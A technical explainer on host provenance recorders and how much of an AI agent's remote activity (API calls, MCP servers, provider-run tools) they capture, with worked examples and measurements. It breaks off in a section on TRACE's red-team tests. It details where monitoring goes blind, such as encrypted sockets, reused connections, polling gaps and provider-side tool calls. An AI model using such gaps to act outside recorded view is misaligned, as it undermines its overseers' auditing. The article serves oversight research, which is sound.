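# Host provenance graphs and the effects of AI agents on remote services

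## What is a host provenance graph, and how do AI agents act beyond the host?

A host provenance graph is a record of how the data on one computer reached its present state. Its vertices represent running programs, the files and other objects they use, and the people or organisations responsible for them. Its edges show which program read, wrote or started what. Someone who finds an unexpected file can follow the edges back to the program that wrote it, and from there to everything the program had already read. Security analysts reconstruct break-ins this way, and scientists use the same kind of record to repeat a computation with the same inputs and software.

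An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model picks an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. If the action changes a local file, the host's provenance graph records the change. If the action is a request to a web service, the change happens on someone else's computer, and the host's graph ends where the data left the host. The importance of this gap depends on what the graph records and how often AI agents act through remote services.

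### Vertices, edges and versions

Most provenance systems take their vocabulary from PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV has three types of vertex. An *entity* is a piece of data, such as a file. An *activity* uses or produces entities; on a computer it is typically a process, a running instance of a program. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program that is responsible for an activity. Despite its name, an AI agent normally appears in a host graph as an activity, because the operating system runs it as a process. The PROV agent attached to it is the user account that started it.

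*Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which an output file *was generated by* a process that *used* an input file and an executable and *was associated with* a user named Aline.

Some older systems use the vocabulary of PROV's predecessor, the Open Provenance Model (OPM), which has nearly the same structure. In OPM, an entity is called an "artifact" and an activity a "process". The relations correspond roughly as follows.

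| What happened | OPM | PROV |
|---|---|---|
| A process read some data | used | used |
| A process wrote some data | wasGeneratedBy | wasGeneratedBy |
| One process started another or passed data to it | wasTriggeredBy | wasInformedBy |
| Somebody was responsible for a process | wasControlledBy | wasAssociatedWith |

The names are in the past tense because the edges point into the past, from a result to whatever it came from.

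If a process read a file and then wrote to it, the graph would contain a loop, with the file and the process each appearing to come from the other. CamFlow, the Linux recorder that Pasquier and colleagues built, avoids loops by adding a vertex for a new version of a file or process whenever information flows into it. The graph then holds the old version of the file, the process after reading it, and the new version of the file, in that order.

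The edges this kind of recorder produces inevitably overstate dependence, because the operating system cannot observe what a program does with the bytes in its memory. If a process reads ten files and writes one, the output appears to depend on all ten. Pasquier and colleagues are similarly cautious about memory shared by several processes. They treat any data entering or leaving one of those processes as if it had also entered or left the shared memory.

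### How a recorder gets its data

Applications do not have to cooperate with the recorder, because it can gather its evidence in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program makes a request to the kernel, called a system call, to open a file, read from it or start another process.

CamFlow collects provenance inside the kernel. Linux has hooks at which security software can allow or refuse an operation, and these run in a fixed order after the kernel's ordinary permission checks. CamFlow puts its own hook last so that it does not record a data flow that another security module then blocks. The hook writes records to a buffer, and a service outside the kernel reads them and passes them on for storage or analysis. SPADE, a system from the research institute SRI International, works mostly from outside the kernel. It can assemble its graph from the system call records that Linux's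 audit system already produces.

SPADE and CamFlow both aim to capture whole-system provenance, which is a graph of all activity that the operating system mediates on one host, recorded without changing the applications. Pasquier and colleagues describe it as a complete picture of a system from initialisation to shutdown. *ProvMark* (Chan, Pasquier and colleagues, 2019) gives reasons to doubt that description. It ran the same small operations under SPADE, CamFlow and a third recorder, OPUS, and compared the resulting graphs automatically. The three recorders produced graphs with different structures for the renaming of a single file.

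The recorders did worse on failed operations. In one test, an unprivileged user tried to overwrite the system's password file by renaming another file over it, and the kernel blocked the attempt. SPADE recorded nothing because by default it requests only successful calls from the audit system. CamFlow also recorded nothing, although its hooks could in principle have caught the attempt. Only OPUS, which intercepts calls to the standard C library, recorded it, but OPUS misses any program that bypasses that library. Chan and colleagues also point out that nobody had a complete formal model of Linux to check such graphs against, so there is no agreed standard for a complete graph even on a single machine.

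*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on "execution provenance", a different kind of graph with a similar name. This graph represents one AI agent's run, and its vertices include prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls, memory items and claims. It also borrows from PROV, but it describes the agent's intentions and evidence rather than the files and processes in a host graph. A run with hundreds of vertices in the execution graph may belong to a single process in the host graph.

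### Sockets, APIs and tool calls

A process communicates over the network by writing data to a *socket*, an operating system object that works much like a file, and reading replies from it. An *HTTP API* is a set of web addresses and message formats that one program uses to request data or changes from another. By convention, each request names the kind of operation: GET reads, POST creates, PATCH alters and DELETE deletes. *TLS* encrypts most of this traffic. The programs at the two ends hold the keys, so anyone who copies the data in transit gets ciphertext.

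An AI agent acts through *tool calls*. In a tool call, the model writes the name of a tool and its arguments in a structured form, and the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result. The tool may be a file editor, a shell command or an API request. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, so even an agent that edits only local files regularly exchanges data with them over the network. Counts of tool calls don't include this traffic.

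The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a common format for offering tools to AI agents. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a client inside the user's application sends the model's tool call to an MCP server, which performs the action and returns the result to the model through the client.

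An MCP server can be local or remote. *Exposed by Design* (2026) explains that a local server is a software package on the user's computer, which the application starts as a child process with the user's permissions. A remote server is a web service, and by May 2026 the internet-scanning firm Censys had identified more than 21,000 that were publicly accessible.

A local MCP server may still act on a remote service. Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025), in *From REST to MCP*, traced the code of 116 official MCP servers and found that 88.6% relied wholly or partly on the vendor's REST API, REST being the most common style of HTTP API. (They had excluded vendors without such an API, so the share among all official servers is presumably lower.) The server from GitHub, which hosts code repositories, is typical. Its tool for searching repositories takes almost the same parameters as the matching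 address in GitHub's API and passes the call straight to it. Such a server can run as a process on the user's machine while the work happens at GitHub. A host recorder would at least show the AI agent's application starting the server process, and that process opening a socket. With a remote MCP server, the process that calls the vendor runs on another machine.

### Do AI agents act mainly through remote services?

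Counts from coding agents, for which we have by far the best data, suggest that they act mostly on the host. Much writing on AI agents assumes that agents act mostly beyond it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), for example, opens with an enterprise agent that reads customer records, queries an external API and sends an email that turns out to disclose something it should not have.

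*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had opted into publishing their logs. Of 1,996,558 tool calls, about 52% read, searched or changed files, counting shell commands such as `ls` and `cat`. Network shell commands such as `curl` and `ssh` made up 1.6%, MCP tools 1.4%, and web searches and page fetches 0.3%.

Those last three add up to 3.3% of calls, which is probably too low for remote work as a whole. Another 10.5% of calls ran the version-control program `git` or GitHub's command-line tool `gh`, a category that includes both commits on the developer's own disk and pushes to GitHub. Even if all of those calls had crossed the network, the total would be under 14%, not counting any remote work among the miscellaneous shell commands, which include `gcloud`, the tool that controls Google's cloud.

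In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern on GitHub's cloud agent platform. Between May 2025 and September 2026, its agents made 28.5 million tool calls in popular public repositories. File operations made up 39.9% of these calls, shell commands 37.4%, and operations on GitHub, such as commenting or reading issues, 3.8%.

Counts of tool calls understate the importance of remote effects, because dozens of local steps may lead to the one remote effect that affects other people. Each of these cloud sessions runs in a fresh, short-lived sandbox, so any lasting result has to leave the sandbox, usually as a pull request (a proposed change to the shared repository). The 363,624 tasks in the dataset involve 317,878 pull requests, while an average session with a log contains 45.6 tool calls. Similarly, in the sessions of Baumann and colleagues, the last tool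 call before the AI agent reports back is most often a `git` or `gh` command.

Evidence is more limited outside programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. Software engineering accounted for nearly half, while business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most. Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls and judged 0.8% of the actions irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The sample covers only one provider and counts each call separately, so a coding agent that edits the same file forty times counts forty times as much as an agent that issues one refund. The calls are also categorized by field of work, which does not show where each action took place.

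Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted 177,436 tools on MCP servers that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, the share of downloads going to "action" tools, which change something instead of reading or analysing it, rose from 27% to 65%. This rise does not by itself show a shift toward remote services, because the category covers editing a file as well as sending an email, and much of the rise came from tools that control a browser or a whole computer, which can act on the host or on a remote service. The downloads come from two package registries that mostly distribute local servers, so the figures leave out many remotely hosted ones, and they don't measure how often agents call the tools. Servers that can make payments, which clearly act beyond the host, increased from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

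Li and colleagues searched the source code of 2,562 MCP servers and found network calls in 1,438, calls that start processes or otherwise control the system in 1,237, and file calls in 613. Some servers are in more than one group. The ability to reach the network is therefore common among published tools, and more common than file access, but these counts don't measure how often anyone uses it.

The assumption fits business agents. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) reports that 52.9% of an enterprise system's 85 production tools only read, while the other 47.1% write or commit changes. Its worked example is a request to create a maintenance ticket for a shop's downtown branch. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), AI agents work in simulations of ten business systems, including Salesforce for customer records, Zendesk for support tickets and Slack for chat. They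 can call every operation, including deleting an issue. Such an agent has little reason to touch a local file. Neither paper measures how often deployed agents make these calls, but outside vendors hold the records that agents act on, so any change to a record is a remote effect.

The premise therefore holds for AI agents that handle customers, sales or tickets in vendors' systems. If we count actions, it does not hold for coding agents working in a repository, because a host graph can record most of what they do until they push their changes. None of these measurements separates local from remote calls across all kinds of agent, so the overall proportion of remote calls is unknown.

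### An example with three machines

Suppose an AI agent runs on host A, an office computer with a provenance recorder, and an employee asks it to sort out some customer complaints. The agent reads `tickets.csv`, a list of the complaints. It fetches an export of account data from server B, which the employee's company also owns and which runs a compatible recorder. It writes a summary to `report.md`. Then it sends requests to create one ticket, update it and delete it to T, a ticket service that another company operates. While handling these three requests, T's software emails a customer and notifies a billing system. The employee's company has an account with T but no access to T's machines.

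The part of A's graph that concerns files is short. One activity stands for the AI agent's process, and a *wasAssociatedWith* edge leads from it to the employee's user account. A *used* edge leads from the process to `tickets.csv`, and a *wasGeneratedBy* edge leads from `report.md` to the process. With CamFlow's versions the process has at least two vertices, one before it read the list and one after, and `report.md` attaches to a later one. (This supposes that the AI agent opens the files itself. Had it run `cat` in a shell, there would be child processes in between, each with an edge back to its parent, *wasTriggeredBy* in OPM's terms.)

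Tracing the origin of `report.md` leads to `tickets.csv` in two steps. That answer is correct but incomplete, because some of the report's contents came from B, and no file on A represents the export unless the AI agent saved it. None of these vertices represents the ticket. Creating, updating and deleting the ticket changed no files on A, and neither did the email or the billing notice, so any evidence of them in A's graph has to come from the sockets.

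## What does the host record when an agent uses a remote service?

When the AI agent creates, updates and deletes its ticket, host A can record which process connected to which address, when, and how many bytes went each way, but it records nothing about the ticket itself.

The agent's process first asks the kernel for a socket with the call `socket`. It then calls `connect` with T's address and port, and the kernel sets up a TCP connection, a two-way channel that delivers bytes in order. After that the process calls `send` to hand bytes to the kernel for transmission and `recv` to collect bytes that have arrived. (Linux has several variants of both calls, and many programs use the ordinary file calls `write` and `read` on a socket.)

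### Three requests as system calls

Suppose the AI agent runs as process 48213, from the program `/usr/bin/python3`, and T is at 203.0.113.80 on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. A recorder that logs every call might produce the records below. The values are invented.

| Time | Call | Bytes | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:42:07.112 | `connect` | none | connection *wasGeneratedBy* process |
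| 10:42:07.131 to 07.240 | `send` and `recv`, several times | 2,210 out, 4,870 in | one for each call |
| 10:42:07.241 | `send` | 1,164 | connection *wasGeneratedBy* process |
| 10:42:07.498 | `recv` | 1,420 | process *used* connection |
| 10:42:09.803 | `send` | 655 | connection *wasGeneratedBy* process |
| 10:42:09.957 | `recv` | 1,431 | process *used* connection |
| 10:42:12.371 | `send` | 402 | connection *wasGeneratedBy* process |
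| 10:42:12.466 | `recv` | 238 | process *used* connection |

The second row is the TLS handshake, in which the two ends agree on keys. The last six rows are the create, update and delete requests and their replies, but only someone who already knows what the agent did can label them. The process encrypts each request before it calls `send`, so the kernel handles ciphertext. The method (POST, PATCH or DELETE), the path, the ticket number and the reply's status code are all encrypted. Software on A could read them unencrypted, but it would have to monitor the application as well as the kernel.

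The return value of `send` is also the same whether T deletes the ticket or refuses because the account lacks permission, since it is only the number of bytes the kernel accepted for transmission.

The graph does preserve the order of events and the possible dependencies between them. In CamFlow, each reply creates a new version of the process, so the update request comes from a version that had already received the reply to the create request. The update request did depend on that reply, because the agent needed the ticket number from it. All three requests also come from versions that had read `tickets.csv`, so an investigator can tell that customers' complaints may have gone to T.

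The longer a process runs, the more inputs each of its outputs may have come from. *TRACE* (Irshad, Ciocarlie and colleagues, 2021) calls this problem dependence explosion. Its system, which builds on SPADE, reduces the problem by modifying programs to mark each pass through their main event-handling loop as a separate unit. An AI agent's cycle of model call and tool call looks like a natural candidate for such a unit, although the method was developed for programs such as web servers and browsers.

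### What recorders keep by default

Few recorders would produce the whole table without extra configuration. According to SPADE's *Collecting system wide provenance on Linux with Audit*, its Linux recorder by default records only the connections a process makes or accepts, so it would produce only the table's first row. Setting `netIO=true` adds sends and receives.

Recording A's own address and port requires another option, `localEndpoints=true`, which activates a kernel module. As Irshad and colleagues explain, Linux's audit logs do not report the local end of a connection. A program passes only the remote address to `connect`, and the kernel usually picks the local port. A sample record from osquery, a monitoring tool that can use the same audit system, lists the program `/usr/bin/curl`, process 30220 and remote port 80, but the local address is empty and the local port is 0. Without the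 local port, two simultaneous connections from one process to the same service look identical.

CamFlow, by Pasquier and colleagues, records each packet as its own vertex, with an identifier built from the source and destination addresses and ports, the protocol, the packet's ID and its TCP sequence number. It also records the payload's length and can store the payload itself, which for T's traffic would be ciphertext.

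The host records much more when an agent uses a command-line tool such as `curl` or `gh`, as coding agents often do. If the agent runs `curl -X DELETE https://t.example/tickets/4711` in a shell, the method, the path and the ticket number are arguments of a new process. Pasquier and colleagues list such arguments among the data objects that appear in a provenance graph. The arguments may also include the access token, which is then kept in the provenance store. The outcome is still missing, because `curl` by default exits with the code for success even if the server returns an error such as "not found". An agent that makes its requests through a library inside one Python process leaves only rows like those in the table.

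### One connection for many requests

The example has a single `connect` for three requests because HTTP software reuses connections. Opening a connection takes a few TCP and TLS exchanges with the server before the first request can go out. To avoid repeating them, HTTP clients and servers have kept connections open by default after a reply since version 1.1, and many libraries maintain a pool of open connections. An AI agent could work through four hundred tickets over one connection, and a recorder that logs only `connect` would produce the same graph as for one ticket.

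Recording every `send` helps with HTTP/1.1, where a client normally waits for each reply before sending the next request on the same connection. An analyst can then estimate the number of requests from the alternation of sends and receives, though a long request may take several sends.

HTTP/2 breaks this pattern through multiplexing. It cuts requests and replies into frames, labels each frame with the number of the exchange it belongs to, and mixes frames from many exchanges on one connection. A client can have dozens of requests open at once and receive the replies in any order. One `send` may contain parts of several requests, or none, since some frames only manage the connection. The labels would separate the requests, but TLS encrypts them along with the contents. HTTP/3 runs over UDP, a protocol without connections, so a client may never call `connect`.

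The number of socket vertices is therefore no guide to the number of actions, and the number of sends is a poor one.

### Addresses that do not identify the service

The remote address in the graph belongs to the machine that answered, which is often not the service's own. Many services use a content delivery network, a company whose machines accept connections for thousands of customers and forward the requests, so those customers share the company's addresses.

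*Pitfall* (2026), a troubleshooting note for operators of Kubernetes clusters, describes a firewall rule that allowed connections only to an address range that Anthropic publishes. The rule blocked every call to Anthropic's API because the programs were connecting to changing, shared addresses of the delivery network Cloudflare. This may not happen in every case. Anthropic's *IP addresses* lists part of the same range as addresses where its services receive connections, so the result may depend on the hostname or the date. Where a service does use shared addresses, an investigator reading A's graph can't tell from the address alone whether the agent connected to T or to another customer of the delivery network.

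Proxies hide the destination completely. The remedy in *Pitfall* is to send all traffic for the API through one proxy inside the cluster. This simplifies the firewall rule, but the proxy becomes the only destination in the graphs of the machines behind it. Many companies route their office computers' web traffic similarly.

A's process needs T's name to look up its address. That lookup is usually also network traffic, so a recorder that keeps only addresses and lengths will record that a lookup took place but not the name.

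### Four routes to the same ticket

So far, the AI agent's own process has called T. The agent could also create the ticket through an MCP server or through tools that the model's provider runs. The table assumes that the agent's application runs on A and that another company operates the remote MCP server. In every case, A's graph also contains the connection that carries prompts to the model provider and the model's answers back.

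| Route | Processes on A | Connection to T in A's graph? | Trace of the three actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local process calls T's API | The agent's process, or a command it starts | Yes | Sends and receives to T |
| A local MCP server calls T's API | The application and the server process | Yes, from the server process | Messages between the two processes, then sends and receives to T |
| A remote MCP server calls T's API | The application | No | Sends and receives to the MCP server |
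| The model provider's servers run the tool | The application | No | Possibly one request to the provider and one reply |

If T runs the remote MCP server itself, the third route does include a connection to T, though perhaps at a different address from T's ordinary API.

Routes three and four differ in which machine connects to the MCP server, but they can look the same to a user, who gives the software the server's web address in both cases. OpenAI's *MCP connections* describes this choice for its Agents API, a service for running AI agents. By default, OpenAI connects from its own systems. A developer can instead set `connection_origin` to `"environment"` to connect from the machine where the agent's session works, or start the MCP server as a process on that machine. That machine may belong to the customer or to OpenAI, so a local server process can still run where the customer has no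 recorder.

OpenAI's more general Responses API also calls remote MCP servers itself. According to OpenAI, the API fetches the server's list of tools, calls the ones the model chooses and returns the results to the model, repeating the calls within a single request if necessary. By default, it requires the developer's approval before sharing data with the server, and each approval takes another exchange with the application.

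The same split exists within Anthropic's products. Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* states that Claude reaches such connectors from Anthropic's cloud, even when the user works in Claude Desktop, a program on their own computer. A connector to a server on a company's private network can therefore fail even if the user's computer can reach that server. Claude Desktop does use the computer's own network for MCP servers listed in its local configuration file, so the same program may take the second route for one tool and the fourth for another. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can make MCP connections locally, according to Anthropic's *What is MCP?*.

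Some tools run on the provider's servers without MCP. Anthropic's *How tool use works* lists web search, page fetching and code execution among these tools, and notes that one request may set off several searches or code runs before the reply arrives. It also reports that customers' own code runs the tools in the vast majority of tool-use traffic on Anthropic's API, but gives no figure. The fourth route therefore probably accounts for a minority of that traffic, though its share may differ in chat products, where users add connectors with a few clicks.

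If the employee had connected T in this way, A might send one request to the provider, whose servers would then create, update and delete the ticket before replying. A's graph would not distinguish this request from a question about the weather. T would not receive A's address either, because requests from Claude come from a range that all of Anthropic's services share, and Anthropic offers no separate addresses for individual organisations. Anthropic says it does not pass users' IP addresses or user IDs to MCP servers, so T can identify the employee only if they logged in to T when they set up the connector.

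The application on A receives a record of each tool call in the provider's reply. Anthropic's *MCP connector* returns one block with the tool's name, the server's name and the arguments, and another with the result. OpenAI's equivalent item contains the arguments and either the output or an error. If the application logs these records, A may hold the ticket number and the outcome. But they are the provider's report of what its servers did, which A's kernel did not observe.

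### Keeping reports and observations apart

Wong and Chen (2026) built *ExecWeave*, a recorder that runs on one machine and collects the AI agent's own trace, such as prompts, tool calls and results. It separately monitors processes, files and sockets through the operating system. It combines both kinds of evidence in one graph and labels each edge with its source. The labels matter because an agent's trace can include a shell command that never ran, and an observed connection does not show which tool call requested it.

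To link the two kinds of evidence, ExecWeave can search for the process that a logged command started. The search begins when the agent declares the command and lasts three seconds by default, or less if the tool call finishes or the agent declares another command. A process is a candidate if its program or its arguments match. If *K*(*s*) is the set of candidates for command *s*, the rule is

φ(*s*) = *r* if *K*(*s*) = {*r*}, and otherwise no link.

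ExecWeave therefore makes a link only when it finds exactly one candidate. Wong and Chen's reason is that blaming one agent for another's action can do more damage than leaving the action unattributed. ExecWeave gives each link a score between 0.80 and 0.95 but never uses scores to choose between candidates. It also labels each link "inferred" and "not causal".

In tests of the rule on artificial event streams, ExecWeave abstained as intended when several processes matched, while a variant forced to pick the nearest candidate made false links. However, when the true process was removed and one lookalike remained, ExecWeave could link the command to the lookalike, a failure the paper calls false uniqueness. A much simpler rule that compared only program paths did equally well on the same tests, so the results support abstaining but not the more elaborate matching.

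The method depends on each action starting a process. A `curl` command starts one, so ExecWeave can connect the tool call to the process and the process to its socket. The agent in the ticket example sends all three requests from a process that was already running, so ExecWeave has no new process to find.

False uniqueness is a practical danger because ExecWeave can easily miss a process. Its portable collector, which works on Linux, macOS and Windows, takes periodic snapshots of running processes and open sockets. Anything that begins and ends between two snapshots goes unrecorded. To measure this blind window, Wong and Chen had a program start a child process at a random moment and hold a network connection open for about the same time. They asked the child to sleep for between 5 and 1,000 milliseconds and set the snapshot interval to between 20 and 500. They ran each of the 48 combinations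 30 times, and report these six:

| Requested sleep | Median lifetime measured | Interval | Processes detected | Sockets detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| 5 ms | 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 25 ms | 36 ms | 50 ms | 17 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| 50 ms | 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| 250 ms | 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 500 ms | 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

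A simple calculation predicts most of these results. If snapshots come at even intervals and a process starts at a random time, the chance of capturing it is its lifetime divided by the interval, up to a maximum of 1. For the 263 ms process, this gives 53%. The observed rate was 43%, a difference within the range of chance for 30 runs. The exception is the first row, where the predicted rate is 82% and the observed rate is 60%. As Wong and Chen note, scheduling delays can make the interval longer than its nominal length, and a few extra milliseconds matter most when the interval is 20 ms.

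By the same arithmetic, snapshots every 500 ms would catch a `curl` command that deletes a ticket in 150 ms less than a third of the time. Reused connections last longer and are easier to catch, but one connection may represent any number of requests. SPADE and CamFlow don't have this gap because they respond to events as they happen. ExecWeave's alternative collector for Linux, which traces system calls, also responds to events, but Wong and Chen did not include it in their controlled measurements.

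The snapshots also increased the median running time by 408.8% for a workload that normally took about 0.09 seconds, by 85.2% for one that took 1.3 seconds and by 62.3% for one that took 4.1 seconds. These times include starting and stopping the collector, which probably explains much of the 408.8% increase. The workloads consisted mostly of file operations and short child processes, so an AI agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model might slow down less.

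In Wong and Chen's one test with a real AI agent framework, the model ran on the same computer. ExecWeave recorded the connection to the model and linked three agents to the framework's process. For hosted models and remote MCP servers, Wong and Chen state that local evidence covers the client's call and the connection but not the work the remote service does.

### Tracking that leaves out the network

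Other recorders for AI agents do not include the connection at all. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, track an AI agent's influence with eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. Agent-Warden begins by marking the agent's process and spreads the mark by four rules:

- A child process inherits the mark of its parent.
- A marked process that writes to a regular file marks the file.
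- An unmarked process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- When a child process ends, its mark passes to its parent.

The last rule overstates influence by design, since the parent may never use anything the child produced, but it keeps short-lived helper processes connected to the agent's activity.

The approach works well for files. In the main test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file, a second command renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script later started a process that read it. Each of Agent-Warden's two versions reconstructed this chain in all 30 of its runs on each of two kinds of processor. The agent's application-level trace, from the monitoring product Langfuse, ended before the unrelated script read the file.

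Agent-Warden added little overhead. Over 90 rounds of a workload that created processes and read, wrote and renamed files, it increased running time by an average of 0.2% or 1.1% on an Intel-compatible machine, depending on the version, and by 3.5% on an ARM machine. On the Intel-compatible machine, individual rounds varied by more than these averages, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.4 percentage points. With 90 rounds, the 1.1% increase is still clearly above zero, but the 0.2% increase could be chance. System processor time rose by 0.6% to 3.7%.

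These figures do not include the overhead of monitoring the network, because none of the rules covers sockets. Cui and colleagues leave network endpoints to future work, along with pipes, which applications usually use to communicate with local MCP servers. In the ticket example, Agent-Warden would mark `report.md` and any process that later read it. It would record no connection to T or server B, so the account data in the report would have no recorded source.

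## How are the graphs of two cooperating hosts joined?

The account data in `report.md` came from server B, which keeps its own provenance graph. A's graph and B's graph each contain a vertex for the connection over which B sent the export. An investigator who can match the two vertices can follow the data from the report on A to a database on B. But the two recorders run separately, and TLS hides the contents of the exchange from both kernels.

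*SPADE* (Gehani and Tariq, 2012) represents a connection between two hosts as a *network artifact*, a vertex that each host can construct from information it already has, without contacting the other. The vertex's identifier combines the time the connection began with the IP addresses and TCP or UDP ports of both ends. TLS leaves the addresses and ports readable because the network needs them to deliver the packets.

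The method works between *cooperating hosts*, machines that run compatible recorders and answer queries about their own graphs. A and B qualify, but the ticket service T doesn't.

### The same vertex, computed twice

Suppose host A has the address 10.20.0.15 and host B has 10.20.0.40. An export program on B listens on port 8443. At 10:41:52 the AI agent's process on A, number 48213, opens a connection to it, and A's kernel assigns the connection local port 51874. On B, process 1907 accepts the connection, reads `accounts.db` and sends the export. If both hosts' recorders log sends and receives, they contain the following records (the values are invented).

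| | Host A | Host B |
|---|---|---|
| Local endpoint | 10.20.0.15, port 51874 | 10.20.0.40, port 8443 |
| Remote endpoint | 10.20.0.40, port 8443 | 10.20.0.15, port 51874 |
| Start time | 10:41:52 | 10:41:52 |
| Edge for the request | artifact *wasGeneratedBy* 48213 | 1907 *used* artifact |
| Edge for the reply | 48213 *used* artifact | artifact *wasGeneratedBy* 1907 |

A's local endpoint is B's remote endpoint, so the recorders need an agreed order for the two, such as putting the machine that opened the connection first. Each can tell which one that was, because A's process called `connect` and B's called `accept`. Both then arrive at the same five values:

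(10:41:52, 10.20.0.15, 51874, 10.20.0.40, 8443)

If both recorders use the same rule to turn these values into an identifier, the identifiers match, and a program that combines the graphs can treat the two vertices as one. A search for the origin of `report.md` then continues past the socket. The file *wasGeneratedBy* process 48213, which *used* the artifact, which *wasGeneratedBy* process 1907, which *used* `accounts.db`. The values include the start time because kernels reuse port numbers, so addresses and ports alone identify a connection only while it is open.

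SPADE's default settings would not produce this path. They record that A's process opened the connection, which creates an edge for the request but none for the reply, so a backward search from `report.md` would never reach the artifact. Tracing a download to its source therefore requires the `netIO=true` option on A and a recorder on B that logs the sending.

Only network artifacts should merge in this way. Host A may also have a process 1907, but it is a different process from B's. Gehani and Tariq give ordinary vertices identifiers that are unique only within their host, so a query that spans hosts has to name both the host and the vertex.

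Ahmad, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Discrepancy Detection in Whole Network Provenance*, call the result *whole-network provenance*: the graphs of the individual hosts together with the flows between them. Write *G*(*H*ᵢ) for the graph of host *H*ᵢ. A flow between two hosts is a pair of network artifacts, one from each graph, that are equal:

*F*ᵢⱼ = (*n*ᵢ, *n*ⱼ), with *n*ᵢ in *G*(*H*ᵢ), *n*ⱼ in *G*(*H*ⱼ), *i* ≠ *j* and *n*ᵢ = *n*ⱼ

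The whole-network graph is the union of all the host graphs and all the flows:

*G*(network) = ⋃ᵢ *G*(*H*ᵢ) ∪ ⋃ᵢⱼ *F*ᵢⱼ

The graphs join where *n*ᵢ = *n*ⱼ, because a union contains each element once and so merges equal artifacts. If the recorders compute even slightly different values for one connection, the union still exists but is disconnected at that point. An unmatched artifact looks the same whether the match failed or the remote machine has no recorder.

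Joining graphs also spreads dependence explosion from one host to the next. If process 1907 had already served 300 other exports, `report.md` would appear to depend on the sources of all 300. The execution units of TRACE, the SPADE-based system, can reduce this for servers with a main event-handling loop. Irshad and colleagues found such loops to be common in the more than 100 open-source applications they examined, 51 of them servers.

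### From copied files to kernel records

SPADE's first version joined the graphs of different hosts through files instead of network connections. Gehani and Tariq trace the project to a 2006 conversation with a member of BaBar, a particle physics experiment with more than 500 physicists and engineers. BaBar's data passed through separately administered computer clusters, and file systems recorded little about a file's history beyond who had created or last changed it, and when.

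SPADEv1 (2008) sent a file's history along with the file. If a program opened the file under a specially extended name, SPADE appended the provenance to the contents. If the program on the receiving host saved the file under a similarly extended name, SPADE removed the provenance from the file and stored it on that host. Ordinary copying tools needed no modification to transfer the combined file. Gehani (2022) recalls, in a retrospective also called *SPADE*, that the idea resembles an earlier project, VEIL, which encoded a video's editing history in its frames.

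If the history is sent with the data, the two hosts don't have to agree about clocks or addresses. But SPADEv1 could only relate a source file to a destination file, and only if someone used the special names. It would have recorded nothing about the export from B unless B had sent it as a file and the AI agent had saved it as one.

From late 2009, a speech technology project with experts from 15 universities and companies used SPADEv1 on hundreds of computers. The participants used it to find bottlenecks and software dependencies, not to certify provenance for each other as Gehani and Tariq had expected. Certification was finer-grained than most situations needed, and adding new attributes or data sources took a lot of work, so a redesign began in 2010.

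SPADEv2 introduced network artifacts and stopped making programs wait until SPADE had recorded each event. It buffers events instead, and loses some when they arrive faster than it can process them. Lost events are more likely to break a link between hosts than a local edge, because a link needs a record from both machines.

The bigger problem was getting the five values. Linux's audit records leave out the local endpoint, so A's record of the example connection would contain B's address and port 8443, while B's would contain A's address and port 51874. The two records would have no address or port in common. A host can look up its own address, and the port B's server listens on is known, but A has no similar way to find the temporary port its kernel chose. On the versions of Mac OS X that Gehani and Tariq tried, the connection records from Apple's audit system contained invalid addresses.

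They worked around this with `lsof`, a utility that lists open files and connections. A separate part of SPADEv2 ran it repeatedly and turned each new connection into a network artifact. It could report a connection within a second, but would probably miss a short-lived one.

Polling is more likely to miss a connection here than in ExecWeave's snapshots of a single machine, because both hosts have to record it. If each host polls once a second, it has a 15% chance of recording a connection that lasts 150 milliseconds. If the two hosts poll independently, the chance that both record it is about 2%. Polling also makes the start time uncertain, since `lsof` shows that a connection exists but not when it began.

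In Gehani and Tariq's performance tests, recording provenance reduced the number of requests that an Apache web server could handle by 12% on Linux and Mac OS X and by 9% on Windows. The tests did not measure how often two hosts' artifacts match.

TRACE replaced the polling with a Linux kernel module called `netio`. The module hooks the system calls that open, accept and use connections, and adds the local address and port to the audit stream. The recorder then receives the details of a connection when the call happens, so it can record short connections as easily as long ones. Irshad and colleagues added the module before the third of five tests against professional attackers. They had extended TRACE to UDP before the second test, and found that the existing tools did not report the local port of a UDP transfer.

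### What TRACE's red-team tests say about links

Over four years, an independent *red team*, a group hired to act as attackers, broke into machines running TRACE. Up to three other teams tried to detect the attacks in TRACE's output. Irshad and colleagues divided each attack into stages, such as gaining access, running a malicious program or sending data out, and checked whether TRACE's data contained evidence of each stage.

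| Engagement | Attacks | Stages | Stages with evidence in the data | Stages that at least one team identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 17 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 4 | 21 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 21 | 17 | 17 |
| 4 | 8 | 41 | 30 | 26 |
| 5 | 3 | 14 | 11 | 1 |

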